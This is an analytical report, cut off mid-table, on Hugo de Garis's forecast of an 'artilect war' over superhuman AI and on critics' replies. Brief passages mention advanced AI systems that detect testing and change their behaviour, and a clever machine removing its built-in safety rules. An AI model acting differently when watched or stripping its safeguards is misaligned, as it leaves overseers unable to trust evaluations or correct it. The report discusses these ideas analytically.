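# Is a war over superhuman AI necessary, or could another catastrophe come first?

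## The question and what it depends on

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts an "artilect war" in the second half of this century between people who want to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans and people determined to stop them. He expects it to kill billions. His prediction raises the questions of whether such a war is necessary and whether another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could end the development of these machines first.

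Before he wrote about war, de Garis (1989) argued in *What If AI Succeeds?* that twenty-first-century politics would probably center on who or what should be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on the question. He set out the parties to the dispute in a later book draft, *The Artilect War* (2001). An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, and "Terrans" oppose it. A 2008 paper by de Garis, also titled *The Artilect War*, treats "Cyborgs" as a separate camp of people who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

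Most recent writing concerns a lower threshold, superhuman AI, which means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Many authors call it superintelligence. An artilect would meet this threshold, but so could a far less capable AI. De Garis has the Terrans strike before any artilect exists, while they can still win, which makes the difference less important to the war.

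### Who would be fighting whom

A "war over AI" can mean three different conflicts. In the war de Garis describes, people fight each other over whether anyone should build superhuman AI at all. The divide is ideological, and de Garis compares it to the twentieth-century dispute between capitalists and communists over who should own capital.

A war between states over AI would not require such a disagreement. Both governments could want superhuman AI and fight because each wants to have it first or to deny it to the other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) separate this danger from two others that a race between the United States and China would bring, that a rival might win and that humans might lose control of what they had built. They look in particular at preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming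 stronger later. Each side would fear the other gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. States that feared such a lead have gone to war in the past, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen here, including that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

De Garis also writes about the rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that neither defense ministry can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots, so both will keep building them. In his account, the rivalry explains why Cosmism is so hard to stop, but it does not determine the sides in the war.

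The version of the war most familiar from film is between machines and humanity. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) analyzes it with the bargaining model of war, in which two parties fight only when they fail to agree on a division of resources that would leave both better off than fighting. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, the ability to reason strategically and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that bargains between such systems and humans would often fail, because each side would struggle to judge its chances of victory and the steady growth of AI capabilities would make any promise to respect a deal hard to believe. One of his remedies is to give AI systems a place in democratic institutions, but that would do little to settle the dispute between Terrans and Cosmists.

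De Garis set this last conflict aside because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines became really smart. "I reject the Terminator scenario," he told Vice. The question of whether a war over superhuman AI is necessary is therefore about humans fighting humans, either as ideological camps or as states. Hostile machines still matter because Terrans would fight for fear of being exterminated by them, whether or not that fear was justified. The two human conflicts can also merge. For example, a government might share the Terrans' fear and bomb a rival's data centers because it expected the rival to lose control of its AI.

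### What "necessary" could mean

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle called a thing necessary if it cannot be otherwise, or if a person must do it to obtain a good or escape an evil, as a sick person must drink medicine to get well. Some people claim that an AI war is unavoidable, others that it must be fought to obtain a good or escape an evil, and others only that it is likely unless somebody prevents it.

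In the strictest sense, the war is necessary only if it will happen whatever people do. Hardly any claim about history is that strong. Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* (1997) offers a more usable standard by treating necessity as a matter of degree. An outcome is more necessary the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. By this standard, the artilect war would be highly necessary if it broke out under many different governments, technologies and orders of events, and contingent if one treaty, or ten more years to negotiate, would have prevented it.

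De Garis moves between the strict claim and the weaker one. In the 2001 draft, he calls the war "almost certain" and says he has tried and failed to find a realistic scenario that avoids billions of deaths, yet elsewhere in the same chapter he writes that advanced AI will "probably" lead to war. In different parts of the 2008 paper, he writes that the war will kill billions, that it is likely, and that the dispute may lead to it. On the fairest reading, he considers the war very likely and knows of no way to prevent it, which does not show that no way exists.

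A critic can refute the claim that war is bound to happen by describing one realistic course of events that ends peacefully. To answer the claim that war is likely, the critic must also show that this course is fairly probable, or that people can make it so.

The remaining sense, that war is required to reach some goal, belongs to ethics and strategy. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional test of last resort, under which a war is necessary only if there is no less harmful way to achieve its just cause. In Lazar's example, killing an attacker who threatens someone's life would be proportionate, but if the victim could stop her by knocking her out, killing her would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. Judging proportionality means comparing an act with doing nothing about the threat, while judging necessity means comparing it with every other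 option that might avert or reduce the threat.

This distinction exposes a gap in the argument that de Garis gives to the Terrans. He writes that they would kill a few million Cosmists for the sake of the survival of billions of people. That is an argument from proportionality, since it compares the killing with doing nothing. To show that the killing is necessary, the Terrans would have to rule out a treaty, a moratorium that inspectors could verify, and ordinary regulation.

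Even the war's proportionality is doubtful on de Garis's own forecast, because he expects it to kill billions rather than the few million that the Terrans plan for. Lazar notes that such judgments must rest on expected harms, meaning harms weighted by their probability, because people have to decide before they know the results. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a war that killed two billion would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 25 percentage points. If we also count future generations, a smaller reduction would be enough. Lazar observes that few people think simply adding up deaths settles such questions, but the calculation shows how much the Terran case depends on a high estimate of the danger and a low estimate of the casualties.

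"Necessary" can also mean either inevitable or needed, and a war could be one without the other. Two frightened governments might stumble into a war that neither needed for its survival. Or force might be the only way to stop a reckless project, but nobody might be willing to use it.

### What it takes for a catastrophe to preempt the war

Medical statisticians face a similar problem, which they call competing risks. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* quotes Gooley and colleagues, who define a competing risk as an event that either prevents the event under study or fundamentally changes its probability. Death is the most prominent example, since a patient who has died cannot later suffer a side effect of the drug.

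One event preempts another if it comes first and removes the other's cause, but not if it only changes the other's probability or date. A war over superhuman AI has two main causes: a real prospect that somebody will build it, and parties willing to fight over that prospect. A catastrophe could remove the prospect by permanently destroying the means of building such AI, or remove the willingness to fight by turning people so firmly against the technology that no major government or company still wanted it.

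Suppose a nuclear war wrecks the chip industry in 2031, and AI development resumes in 2045 with the same technical knowledge and the same rivalries. The catastrophe would have come first, but it would only have postponed the contest over superhuman AI. It might even have made that contest more dangerous, if the survivors trusted one another less.

How long AI development is interrupted is therefore a separate question from whether the cause of war disappears. In this report, a delay slows frontier AI development for less than five years, and a halt stops it worldwide for five years or more. A blockade of Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, would cause a delay if manufacturers elsewhere made up the loss within three years. A nuclear war would cause a halt if it left no country able to make advanced chips for a decade. The collapse of one country's AI industry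 would not count as a halt if another country continued frontier development.

An intermediate catastrophe is a large disaster that technology causes before superhuman AI exists. A pandemic that began with a laboratory-made virus would be an example, but an asteroid impact would not, because no technology caused it. Such a catastrophe might halt the development of superhuman AI, delay it, or do neither.

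Taiwan also shows how the categories can overlap. If China and the United States went to war over the island mainly because of its chips, that would be a war between states over AI, not a catastrophe that came before one. If they fought over the island's political status and the war stopped AI development as a side effect, it would be an intermediate catastrophe. The motives would probably be mixed. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen an existing dispute, so anyone who estimates the two risks separately has to avoid counting the same war twice.

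De Garis claims that if people see artilects coming, they will go to war over them, and from this he forecasts a war this century. A catastrophe that ended AI research forever before such a war would make the forecast false, but it would provide no evidence about whether people who saw artilects coming would fight.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

De Garis's timetable depended on how he thought machines would become intelligent. He estimated that the human brain processes 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>4</sup> connections each and by 10 bits per second for each connection. The best supercomputers of 2008 came close to that figure, he wrote, but were far from intelligent by human standards. He thought that making them intelligent required knowing how the brain uses its circuits, and that neuroscientists would learn this only with the help of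 nanotechnology, especially molecule-sized robots that could explore a living brain. In 2001 he had expected near-human AI to take decades and had doubted that artilects would arrive within the 30 to 40 years he thought he had left to live.

Capable systems arrived earlier and by another route. For at least a decade the field has relied on deep learning, which Rendall and colleagues describe as turning ever-larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance. It required neither molecular robots nor a theory of how brains produce intelligence. As of late 2026, coding agents, which are AI systems that program on their own, play a crucial part in engineering new AI. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The most advanced systems can often tell when researchers are testing them, and sometimes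 change their behavior accordingly. Some researchers maintain that AI with human-level general abilities already exists. Superhuman AI does not exist, but many experts now expect it within years or a few decades.

The sooner superhuman AI arrives, the less time there is for another catastrophe to come first. The hazard rate of an event is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that it strikes within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At an illustrative rate of 1 percent, counting from 2026, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 47 percent if superhuman AI arrives in 2090 and about 10 percent if it arrives in ten years. But the hazard rate may not stay constant. Some analysts warn that AI could help states or small groups invent new biological weapons, and a rate of 5 percent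 over the same ten years would raise the chance to about 40 percent. These figures cover only whether the catastrophe comes first, not whether it would remove the cause of the war.

The faster route also changes who is likely to be involved. De Garis imagined households full of robots that grew cleverer every year, a long public debate, and political parties formed around the question. He also imagined a global government by the middle of the century, which the Terrans would seize in a coup. If superhuman AI arrives within a decade or so, such mass movements may not have time to form. The decisions would then fall mostly to today's governments and companies, which makes a war between states the more pressing of the two human conflicts.

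Five positions answer these questions in different ways, and a person could consistently hold several of them at once:

- De Garis holds that a war between Cosmists and Terrans is close to certain once people see that artilects are coming.
- Others reply that people can disagree bitterly about superhuman AI and still settle the matter without a war.
- Some scholars of international relations argue that states could fight to gain advanced AI or to deny it to a rival, even if neither side objects to the technology itself.
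- Various authors, in papers, essays and forum posts that share no founding text, suggest that a nuclear war, a pandemic or another intermediate catastrophe could halt AI development before any such contest.
- A further possibility is that a disaster too small to cripple the AI industry would still frighten governments into banning superhuman AI, and so remove the cause of the war by political means.

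## The case that war is coming: de Garis's argument

De Garis developed his argument over almost two decades, predicting a larger war as he went. In his first papers, he thought a ban or emigration might still prevent it. By 2001 he saw no realistic way to avoid it.

### How the forecast developed

De Garis's 1989 article calling for a world conference discussed several rival scenarios for the rise of the artilect. He was more specific in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989. There he compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He expected humanity to face the decision within 20 to 50 years. He also foresaw a bitter conflict between Cosmists and "Terras", as he then called the Terrans, on "a planetary and military scale".

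The same essay offered two remedies. One was a ban, or at least a moratorium, on development beyond an agreed point, enforced by a skeleton world government. The other was to ship the Cosmists to a distant planet and let them build their artilects there. De Garis admitted that some Terran politicians would find even this too risky, because the artilects might come back. He did not estimate how many people a war would kill.

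De Garis still had the Cosmists emigrating in 1997, when he told *Wired* that they would escape from an Earth dominated by Terrans, as Finney reported in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). In the 2001 draft, their departure leads to the war. De Garis imagines that after a series of accidents with smart machines, the United Nations tries to ban artificial intelligence above a safe level, and eventually every country adopts the Terran position. The Cosmists go into hiding. A few hundred of them then settle on an asteroid, posing as miners or a religious order, and work on both artilects and weapons. One possible weapon is a "nano-plague" of molecule-sized robots that destroys human brains. When the Terrans discover the colony and threaten it, the two sides enter a new balance of terror, and the war begins if that balance fails.

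De Garis published the book in 2005. According to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, Cosmists still hope to leave the planet to the Terrans. In the 2008 conference paper, de Garis moves the war back to Earth. Public alarm turns into panic as household robots approach human intelligence. Terrans assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories, then seize a world government and begin a purge. The Cosmists have prepared for this and strike back. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, their weapons would probably be based on nanotechnology.

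The two camps are the same in every version of de Garis's argument, but the events that lead to war change. In the 1990 essay a world government was supposed to prevent the conflict, while in the 2008 paper the capture of a world government sets it off. De Garis says in the 2001 draft that the details matter little to him, because many different scenarios end in the same war. But these scenarios all rely on the same assumptions about what the two camps want and how far they would go. If they were independent, their agreement would be good evidence that the war is necessary in Ben-Menahem's sense, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on where events start.

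### What each camp believes

"Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," de Garis writes in the 2001 draft, although he also wants the public to have the chance to stop people like him. The Cosmist case begins with the size of the universe. People live about 80 years on one planet among a trillion trillion stars, and in his view their minds and bodies are too limited to explore or understand much of the universe. Artilects could do both, and they need never die. Building them would also give scientists a religion that does not conflict with what they know.

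De Garis illustrates this with a parable in which a powerful visitor came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into multicellular life. Plants, animals and Beethoven would never have existed. The bacteria would have been better off, since larger creatures went on to eat vast numbers of them, but he expects us to see the visitor's act as a tragedy. To a Cosmist, stopping evolution at the human level would be a similar loss. The most extreme Cosmists would trade a billion human lives for one artilect, a view de Garis says he does not share.

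The Terrans appeal to self-defense. A court would not convict someone who shot a burglar to stop him from killing the family, and the Terrans would see themselves as protecting the whole species. Their most technical argument is that nobody could know in advance how an artilect would treat people. De Garis built artificial neural circuits by "evolutionary engineering", which means changing the circuits at random, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. Because this procedure selects circuits only by their performance, the engineer does not need to understand how they work, and usually does not. He thought that anything as complex as an artilect would have to be built this way.

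He therefore argues that engineers could not guarantee safety by building in rules like the science fiction author Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and that a sufficiently clever machine could remove such rules anyway. Testing would not guarantee safety either, since a machine of human-level intelligence might become dangerous during the test. This part of the argument still holds up well because deep learning, though it works differently from evolutionary engineering, also improves a network's score without requiring anyone to understand the result.

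The remaining Terran motives are more emotional. Terrans would feel horror at the thought of children with machine minds, and anger that Cosmists were gambling with the lives of people who had never agreed to it.

Some Cyborgs hope to end the dispute by turning everyone into artilects. De Garis replies that this would work only if all of humanity changed at the same speed. He calculates that an implant of a few cubic millimeters would outperform the brain around it by a factor of billions of trillions. Terrans could not tell someone with such an implant from an ordinary person, so de Garis expects the spread of Cyborgs to make Terrans more afraid and lead them to attack sooner.

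### The argument as a chain of premises

Taken together, the 2001 draft and the 2008 paper contain an argument with seven premises:

1. Engineers can build artilects this century.
2. People divide almost evenly over whether to build them and cannot compromise.
3. Curiosity, profit and military rivalry keep the builders going despite the opposition.
4. The Terrans would accept millions of deaths in order to save billions of people.
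5. The Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they strike first.
6. The Cosmists foresee the attack and arm themselves, which turns a massacre into a war.
7. Late twenty-first-century weapons raise the death toll into the billions.

The war that de Garis predicts requires nearly all of these premises to be true. If each were 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven being true would be about 48 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, one would have to be more than 99 percent sure of each premise. "Almost certain", the phrase de Garis uses in 2001, is therefore a very demanding claim.

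De Garis supports the first premise by extrapolating the shrinking of computer chips. He expected memories to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object contains roughly 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, and if each could switch in a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds), he estimates that the object could process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits per second, which is 10<sup>24</sup> times his estimate for the human brain. No such memory was on the market by 2020, but the missed date does little to weaken his case. He also argues that nature already assembles intelligent brains out of molecules, so engineers should eventually manage it too. The Terrans could also go to war because they believe artilects are coming, even if they are wrong.

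The speed of progress matters more. De Garis defined the "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point when their intelligence rises sharply. A reader objected that machines might develop too fast for two hostile movements to form, and de Garis agreed that this would prevent the war. He thought less than five years would probably be too short and ten might be enough. He expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and probably to last for decades.

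De Garis thought the public and governments would need five to ten years to react. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that would take them until sometime between late 2027 and late 2032. Superhuman AI before the end of 2027 would therefore probably leave the Terrans too little time, while superhuman AI in 2050 would leave them plenty. An arrival around 2030 would fall within the range. His prediction of war thus fits the slower of today's forecasts better than the faster ones. But he also thought that if superhuman AI arrived quickly, people might have to fight the machines instead of each other.

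### How people divide

The evidence for an even split comes from votes de Garis held at the end of his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build "godlike" machines even though they might decide to wipe out humanity. He expected about 10 percent to say yes in the first vote, but close to 50 percent did, and later votes usually fell between 40 and 60 percent. He suspected at first that people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them, so he began to describe the dangers more vividly, but the results hardly changed.

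These votes show that the Cosmist position appeals to more people than one might expect, but we cannot infer from them how humanity would divide. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are probably more interested in technology than most, and they voted just after hearing a Cosmist speak. De Garis does not report how many people voted or how many talks he counted. The question also doesn't specify the size of the risk, so two people could give opposite answers because one imagined a danger of 1 percent and the other 50 percent.

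His account of the voters weakens the premise further. Only a minority belonged clearly to one camp, and most felt strongly both ways, as he did. He concedes in the 2001 draft that he describes the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect" and that opinion is probably "smoothly distributed" between them. He takes the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict will be, but a population in which most people see both sides can also vote 50 to 50, and it is very different from one that has split into two armies.

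De Garis also drops the even split when he describes the future. In the 2001 scenario, he expects fear to win over the majority "when push really comes to shove", and from then on the Cosmists are a small and hunted minority. A large majority facing a few thousand determined opponents would normally use the police rather than fight a war.

De Garis believes that people cannot compromise because the choice is binary. As he told Vice, "We either build them or we don't." This is true of any one machine at a given time, but people can argue about how intelligent a machine may be, who may build it, and how long to wait. His own scenario includes such a limit, a ban on intelligence above a safe level that leaves useful household robots legal.

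### Who would hold the weapons

The third premise is among the stronger ones. In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes an economy that depends on conversation machines, robot teachers and household robots, in which millions of people would lose their livelihoods if development stopped. He also expects "creeping Cosmism", in which one institution after another asks for slightly smarter computers. The military pressure would be greater still. He thinks that if the public turned against AI, governments would move the research into secret laboratories, protect the researchers even from a Terran majority, and prefer to hire young scientists with Cosmist opinions.

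This is a plausible account of why a ban would be difficult, but it implies that the armed forces would side with the Cosmists. The 2008 paper describes Cosmism as "entrenched" in the defense departments of China and the United States, yet a few pages later the Terrans take over a world government and start exterminating the Cosmists. De Garis does not explain how the Terrans would win over or defeat armed forces that had supported Cosmism for decades.

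The two claims are hard to reconcile even if one follows the other in time. Once a world government exists, national defense ministries have no rivals to fear and lose their reason for building ever more intelligent weapons. The strongest force behind the builders would then disappear just before the war it is supposed to help cause. De Garis also writes in the glossary of the 2001 draft that a global state would "banish major wars from the planet". A coup might start a civil war in such a state, but he would need to explain why the state could end every other kind of war but not this one.

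The asteroid scenario has the opposite problem, because every government is Terran and the Cosmists are a few hundred people who must invent a weapon better than anything on Earth. De Garis thinks they might succeed because they would include some of the richest and most brilliant people alive. Yet he also thinks a colony could not escape into deep space, because billions of Terrans would design a faster missile. If the Terrans would win that technological race, they would probably win the arms race too. They would then likely make a one-sided attack on the colony, which would kill far fewer people than a war between equals.

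### The death toll

De Garis derives his figure of billions of dead from a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second World War. He extends the curve to the end of the twenty-first century and concludes that any major war then would kill billions.

We can reconstruct the calculation. If we take 75 million for the Second World War and measure from 1815 to 1945, the toll rose 75-fold in 130 years, which means that it doubled about every 21 years. Another 135 years at that pace gives about 6.6 billion deaths in 2080. The result depends heavily on which figures one chooses, even among those that de Garis himself provides:

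| Figures used | Doubling time | Projected deaths in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War, at 50 million | 23 years | 2.9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War, at 75 million | 21 years | 6.6 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War, at 100 million | 20 years | 11.9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and First World War only | 24 years | 2.2 billion |
| First World War and Second World War only, at 75 million | 14 years | 56 billion |

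Two of these projections exceed the number of people now alive. Even the middle estimate passes today's population of 8.2 billion in about 2086. An exponential curve through three points can produce almost any large number if extended as far into the future as the points reach into the past. De Garis is also imprecise with his other totals. He puts twentieth-century political deaths at about 200 million in the 2001 draft and in his short essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, but about 300 million in the 2008 paper.

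The trend also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China between 1850 and 1864, killed at least 20 million people by common estimates. De Garis gives about the same figure for the First World War, which was fought half a century later with much more advanced weapons. If the graph included the Taiping Rebellion, the rise would no longer look like a steady result of better technology.

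The trend also did not continue after 1945. If it had, a major war in 2026 would kill about 1.1 billion people. The deadliest wars since 1945, including those in Korea, Vietnam and Congo, killed a few million people each, even though the world's population more than tripled and weapons became far more powerful.

De Garis could fairly reply that he means wars on the scale of the two world wars, and that none has happened since. But the graph would then show only how deadly such a war might be, not how likely it is. The prospect of more deaths may even make war less likely, if leaders avoid wars that they expect to be catastrophic. Nuclear and biological weapons are destructive enough to make a war that kills billions physically possible, but the graph adds no further evidence of this.

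### Whether a first strike makes sense

De Garis argued in 2001 that the Terrans have reason to attack early, because they would have at least an even chance of winning against other humans but no chance against advanced artilects. Whether the attack would save lives depends on how many people it kills and how much danger it removes.

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number the war would kill, *p* the chance that artilects exterminate humanity if the Terrans do nothing, and *q* the chance that they do so after a war. Without a war, the expected number of deaths is *pN*. With a war it is *D* + *q*(*N* − *D*), because the artilects can kill only those who survive the fighting. A first strike therefore saves lives on average only if

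*pN* > *D* + *q*(*N* − *D*).

Suppose the war kills 3 billion of today's 8.2 billion people and removes the danger completely, so that *q* is zero. Then *p* must be greater than 3 divided by 8.2, so the war must lower the risk of extinction by more than about 37 percentage points. The Terrans, however, plan to kill only a few million Cosmists. If 5 million people died, a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points would be enough. The attack therefore looks reasonable to Terrans who expect a quick victory, but much less reasonable to those who believe de Garis's forecast.

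The calculation gets worse for the Terrans if they might lose. If they have an even chance of winning, and the danger stays the same if the Cosmists win, an attack would save lives only if the risk of extinction were above 54 percent. Yet de Garis writes that the chance of extermination "may be remote". He also expects that new Cosmists would appear after every defeat and that the cycle might repeat "until eventually the Cosmists win". In that case, the Terrans would be sacrificing billions of people only to delay a Cosmist victory.

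The Terrans could answer by counting the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. If we include 100 billion future people, a war that kills 3 billion and removes the danger would be expected to save more lives than it takes, even if the risk of extinction was only 3 percent. But the Terrans would then also have to count the chance that the war itself destroyed humanity, which is hard to dismiss when de Garis expects plagues of self-reproducing robots. They could also answer that no risk of extinction is acceptable. This does not favor war either, since de Garis writes that humanity might kill itself off "or almost" in the fighting.

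The fifth and sixth premises are also in tension. The better the Cosmists prepare their reply, the less the Terrans gain by striking first. De Garis compares the standoff to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those two countries never fought the war both had prepared for. The comparison is imperfect because the Terrans believe they will be helpless once artilects exist, so waiting is more dangerous for them than it was for either superpower.

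This closing window is the best part of de Garis's argument. It provides a real motive for war, though it does not make war certain, and it could lead frightened people to attack even when the expected losses exceeded the gains. But they would have to believe they knew roughly when the window would close. An early attack might kill billions to prevent something that was never going to happen, and a late one would fail. If the Cosmists worked in secret, the Terrans might strike in panic or might not notice the danger until it was too late.

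### The ways out that de Garis rejects

In the 2001 draft, de Garis lists eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe and explains why he finds none of them likely. The Terrans might crush the Cosmists quickly, with a few million deaths. Cosmism might become so unpopular that it dies out. Everyone might become a Cyborg. People might get used to the artilects, which would then leave the planet. In the other four scenarios, the Cosmists escape into deep space. There, either the Cosmists die out or their artilects leave for the stars, destroy one another, or fall victim to more advanced artilects from elsewhere.

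His comments on these scenarios are less pessimistic than his conclusion. He calls it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people adapt to artilects and the artilects leave. He says the scenario in which a colony's artilects leave the solar system "might just be the one that happens in reality". He dismisses the first scenario on the grounds that Terran leaders would never tolerate the risk, but his argument already assumes this, so it isn't a separate reason to believe his conclusion.

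None of the eight is a lasting political agreement. De Garis does not consider a treaty with inspections, or a decision to wait 50 years and then reconsider. The omission is surprising because he proposed a moratorium in his 1990 essay and expects every country to adopt a ban in the 2001 draft itself. He assumes the ban would fail because a Cosmist with nanotechnology might be able to build an artilect in a basement, where only a police state could find it. But developers of the most advanced AI in 2026 need large data centers and many specialized chips, which are much harder to hide.

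## The case that the dispute can stay peaceful

Most of de Garis's critics accept that people will quarrel over superhuman AI but doubt that the quarrel has to end in war. Their reasons include trust in the machines themselves and the observation that opponents of a technology rarely have an army. Organized opposition to AI has grown quickly since 2025, so we can now check some of these arguments against events.

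### Goertzel's hope for a peaceful rise

The critic closest to de Garis is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wants to build artilects and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. De Garis told an interviewer that he and Goertzel had essentially the same vision, with humanity as a stepping-stone to artilects. They differed over politics, because Goertzel expected the artilects to rise peacefully.

Two committed Cosmists disagree about whether there will be a war, so the prospect of artilects does not by itself imply one. The forecast depends on how people behave when they are frightened, and experience in building AI does not make either man especially qualified to predict that.

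De Garis and Goertzel took up the subject again at Future Day 2026, in a conversation that Adam Ford moderated. The announced questions were whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. According to the running order in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, de Garis opened for about 21 minutes and Goertzel answered for 14. After they debated each other directly, Ford asked what would motivate an AI to act morally. De Garis then discussed what happens when AI becomes extremely powerful, and Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.

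The Terrans would have nothing to fight about if artilects treated people with compassion, which is Goertzel's topic. De Garis usually answers that nobody can know in advance whether they would. An optimist could reply that each generation of AI gives people more experience of how such machines behave, so they will not have to decide blindly. A long record of good conduct might calm most people. But that record is weaker evidence if the machines behave well only when they notice they are being tested.

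### Kurzweil on merging and on narrow limits

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long expected people to merge with machines, first through implants and later through microscopic robots in the brain. If nearly everyone becomes part machine, no clear line will separate Cosmists from Terrans, and it will be hard to recruit soldiers to fight a group that includes their own families. De Garis answers that the spread of Cyborgs would alarm the remaining Terrans and make them attack sooner.

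Which of them is right probably depends on speed. If implants spread through the whole population over 30 years, as eyeglasses and hearing aids did over a longer period, few people would be left without them to be alarmed. If only the rich could afford implants, and became vastly more intelligent within five years, almost everyone else would be frightened. Current events favor neither scenario, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 run in data centers and brain implants still serve mainly to restore lost abilities such as hearing or movement. If superhuman AI arrives within a decade, people will have to settle the dispute before many of them could merge with machines.

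Kurzweil has another reply that does not depend on implants. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) answers Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who wanted to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real but wanted to give up only specific dangerous things, rather than whole fields such as nanotechnology or, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski demanded, all modern technology. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that engineers not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators to oversee the work and police to watch for abuse.

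Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy both thought technology should progress, and that they differed only over how finely to draw the limits. This contradicts de Garis's claim that the choice is binary, and people who disagree only about limits can bargain over them.

This idea is hard to apply to AI. A nanotechnologist can give up self-copying devices and still make useful materials, because the dangerous property is separate from the useful one. The general intelligence that makes superhuman AI dangerous is also what makes it useful. A narrow limit might still work if it covered something separable, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human approval, but AI builders would give up more by accepting it than nanotechnologists did.

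Parts of Kurzweil's essay even support de Garis. He called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" and warned that broad bans would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. De Garis relies on the same pressures to explain why the Cosmists would not stop.

Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses because defenses had improved along with them. He estimated the damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That is plausible for threats that cause small disasters before large ones, but it offers little reassurance about a machine whose first serious failure could leave people unable to respond.

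### Notaro on gradual acceptance

In *Transhumanism*, Kris Notaro (2014) notes that people already alter their brains with caffeine, antidepressants and mood stabilizers, and that hardly anyone considers this a reason to fight. He expects the majority to accept gene therapy for better thinking, or a wireless link between brain and computer, in the same way. He thinks transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits, is inevitable, "but a Gigadeath war is not". He asks both supporters and opponents of the technology not to start one.

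This reply is plausible because people have come to terms with many alarming inventions this way, including organ transplants and in vitro fertilization. No one in such a process ever faces a single decision worth a war. De Garis's "creeping Cosmism" is a similar process, but he expects it to end in panic once household robots come close to human intelligence.

Notaro has no answer to that, because he is writing about enhancement, which he says is not artificial intelligence. Someone who welcomes a brain implant may still be terrified of an independent machine. He is right that people choose whether to fight, but that does not make war unlikely, since people also chose to fight past wars.

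Notaro raises another possibility that de Garis neglects. Extremist groups may take the prediction of an artilect war seriously and rebel against the technology because of it, so the prediction could help cause the violence it describes.

### Whether opponents could fight a war

In an online forum more than a decade ago, one commenter called the artilect war silly, arguing that Luddites have never had much power and are not usually warlike. The commenter expected bigger green movements, campaigns like those against genetically modified crops, and demands to tax people who grew rich from technology. Another participant asked whether de Garis had justified his claim at all, and thought it sounded more like storytelling than forecasting.

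De Garis would answer that the Terrans will not be a fringe, because he expects fear to lead most of the public to side with them. Whether he is right depends on how many people come to oppose superhuman AI and whether they unite as a group.

### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Most Americans are now wary of AI. In a poll of registered voters cited by Fortune (2026), 26 percent viewed it favorably and 46 percent negatively. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted the development of AI at or above the level of human experts to be slow and heavily regulated. In the same survey, two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely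 (a chance of at least 61 percent) to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards.

General unease of this kind says little about camps, because a person can want AI to slow down without wanting to forbid it. The poll behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more useful here. The institute, which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Most of its policy questions forced respondents to choose between two options, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Three of the pairs show how opinion is distributed:

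| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Safety standards or an outright ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

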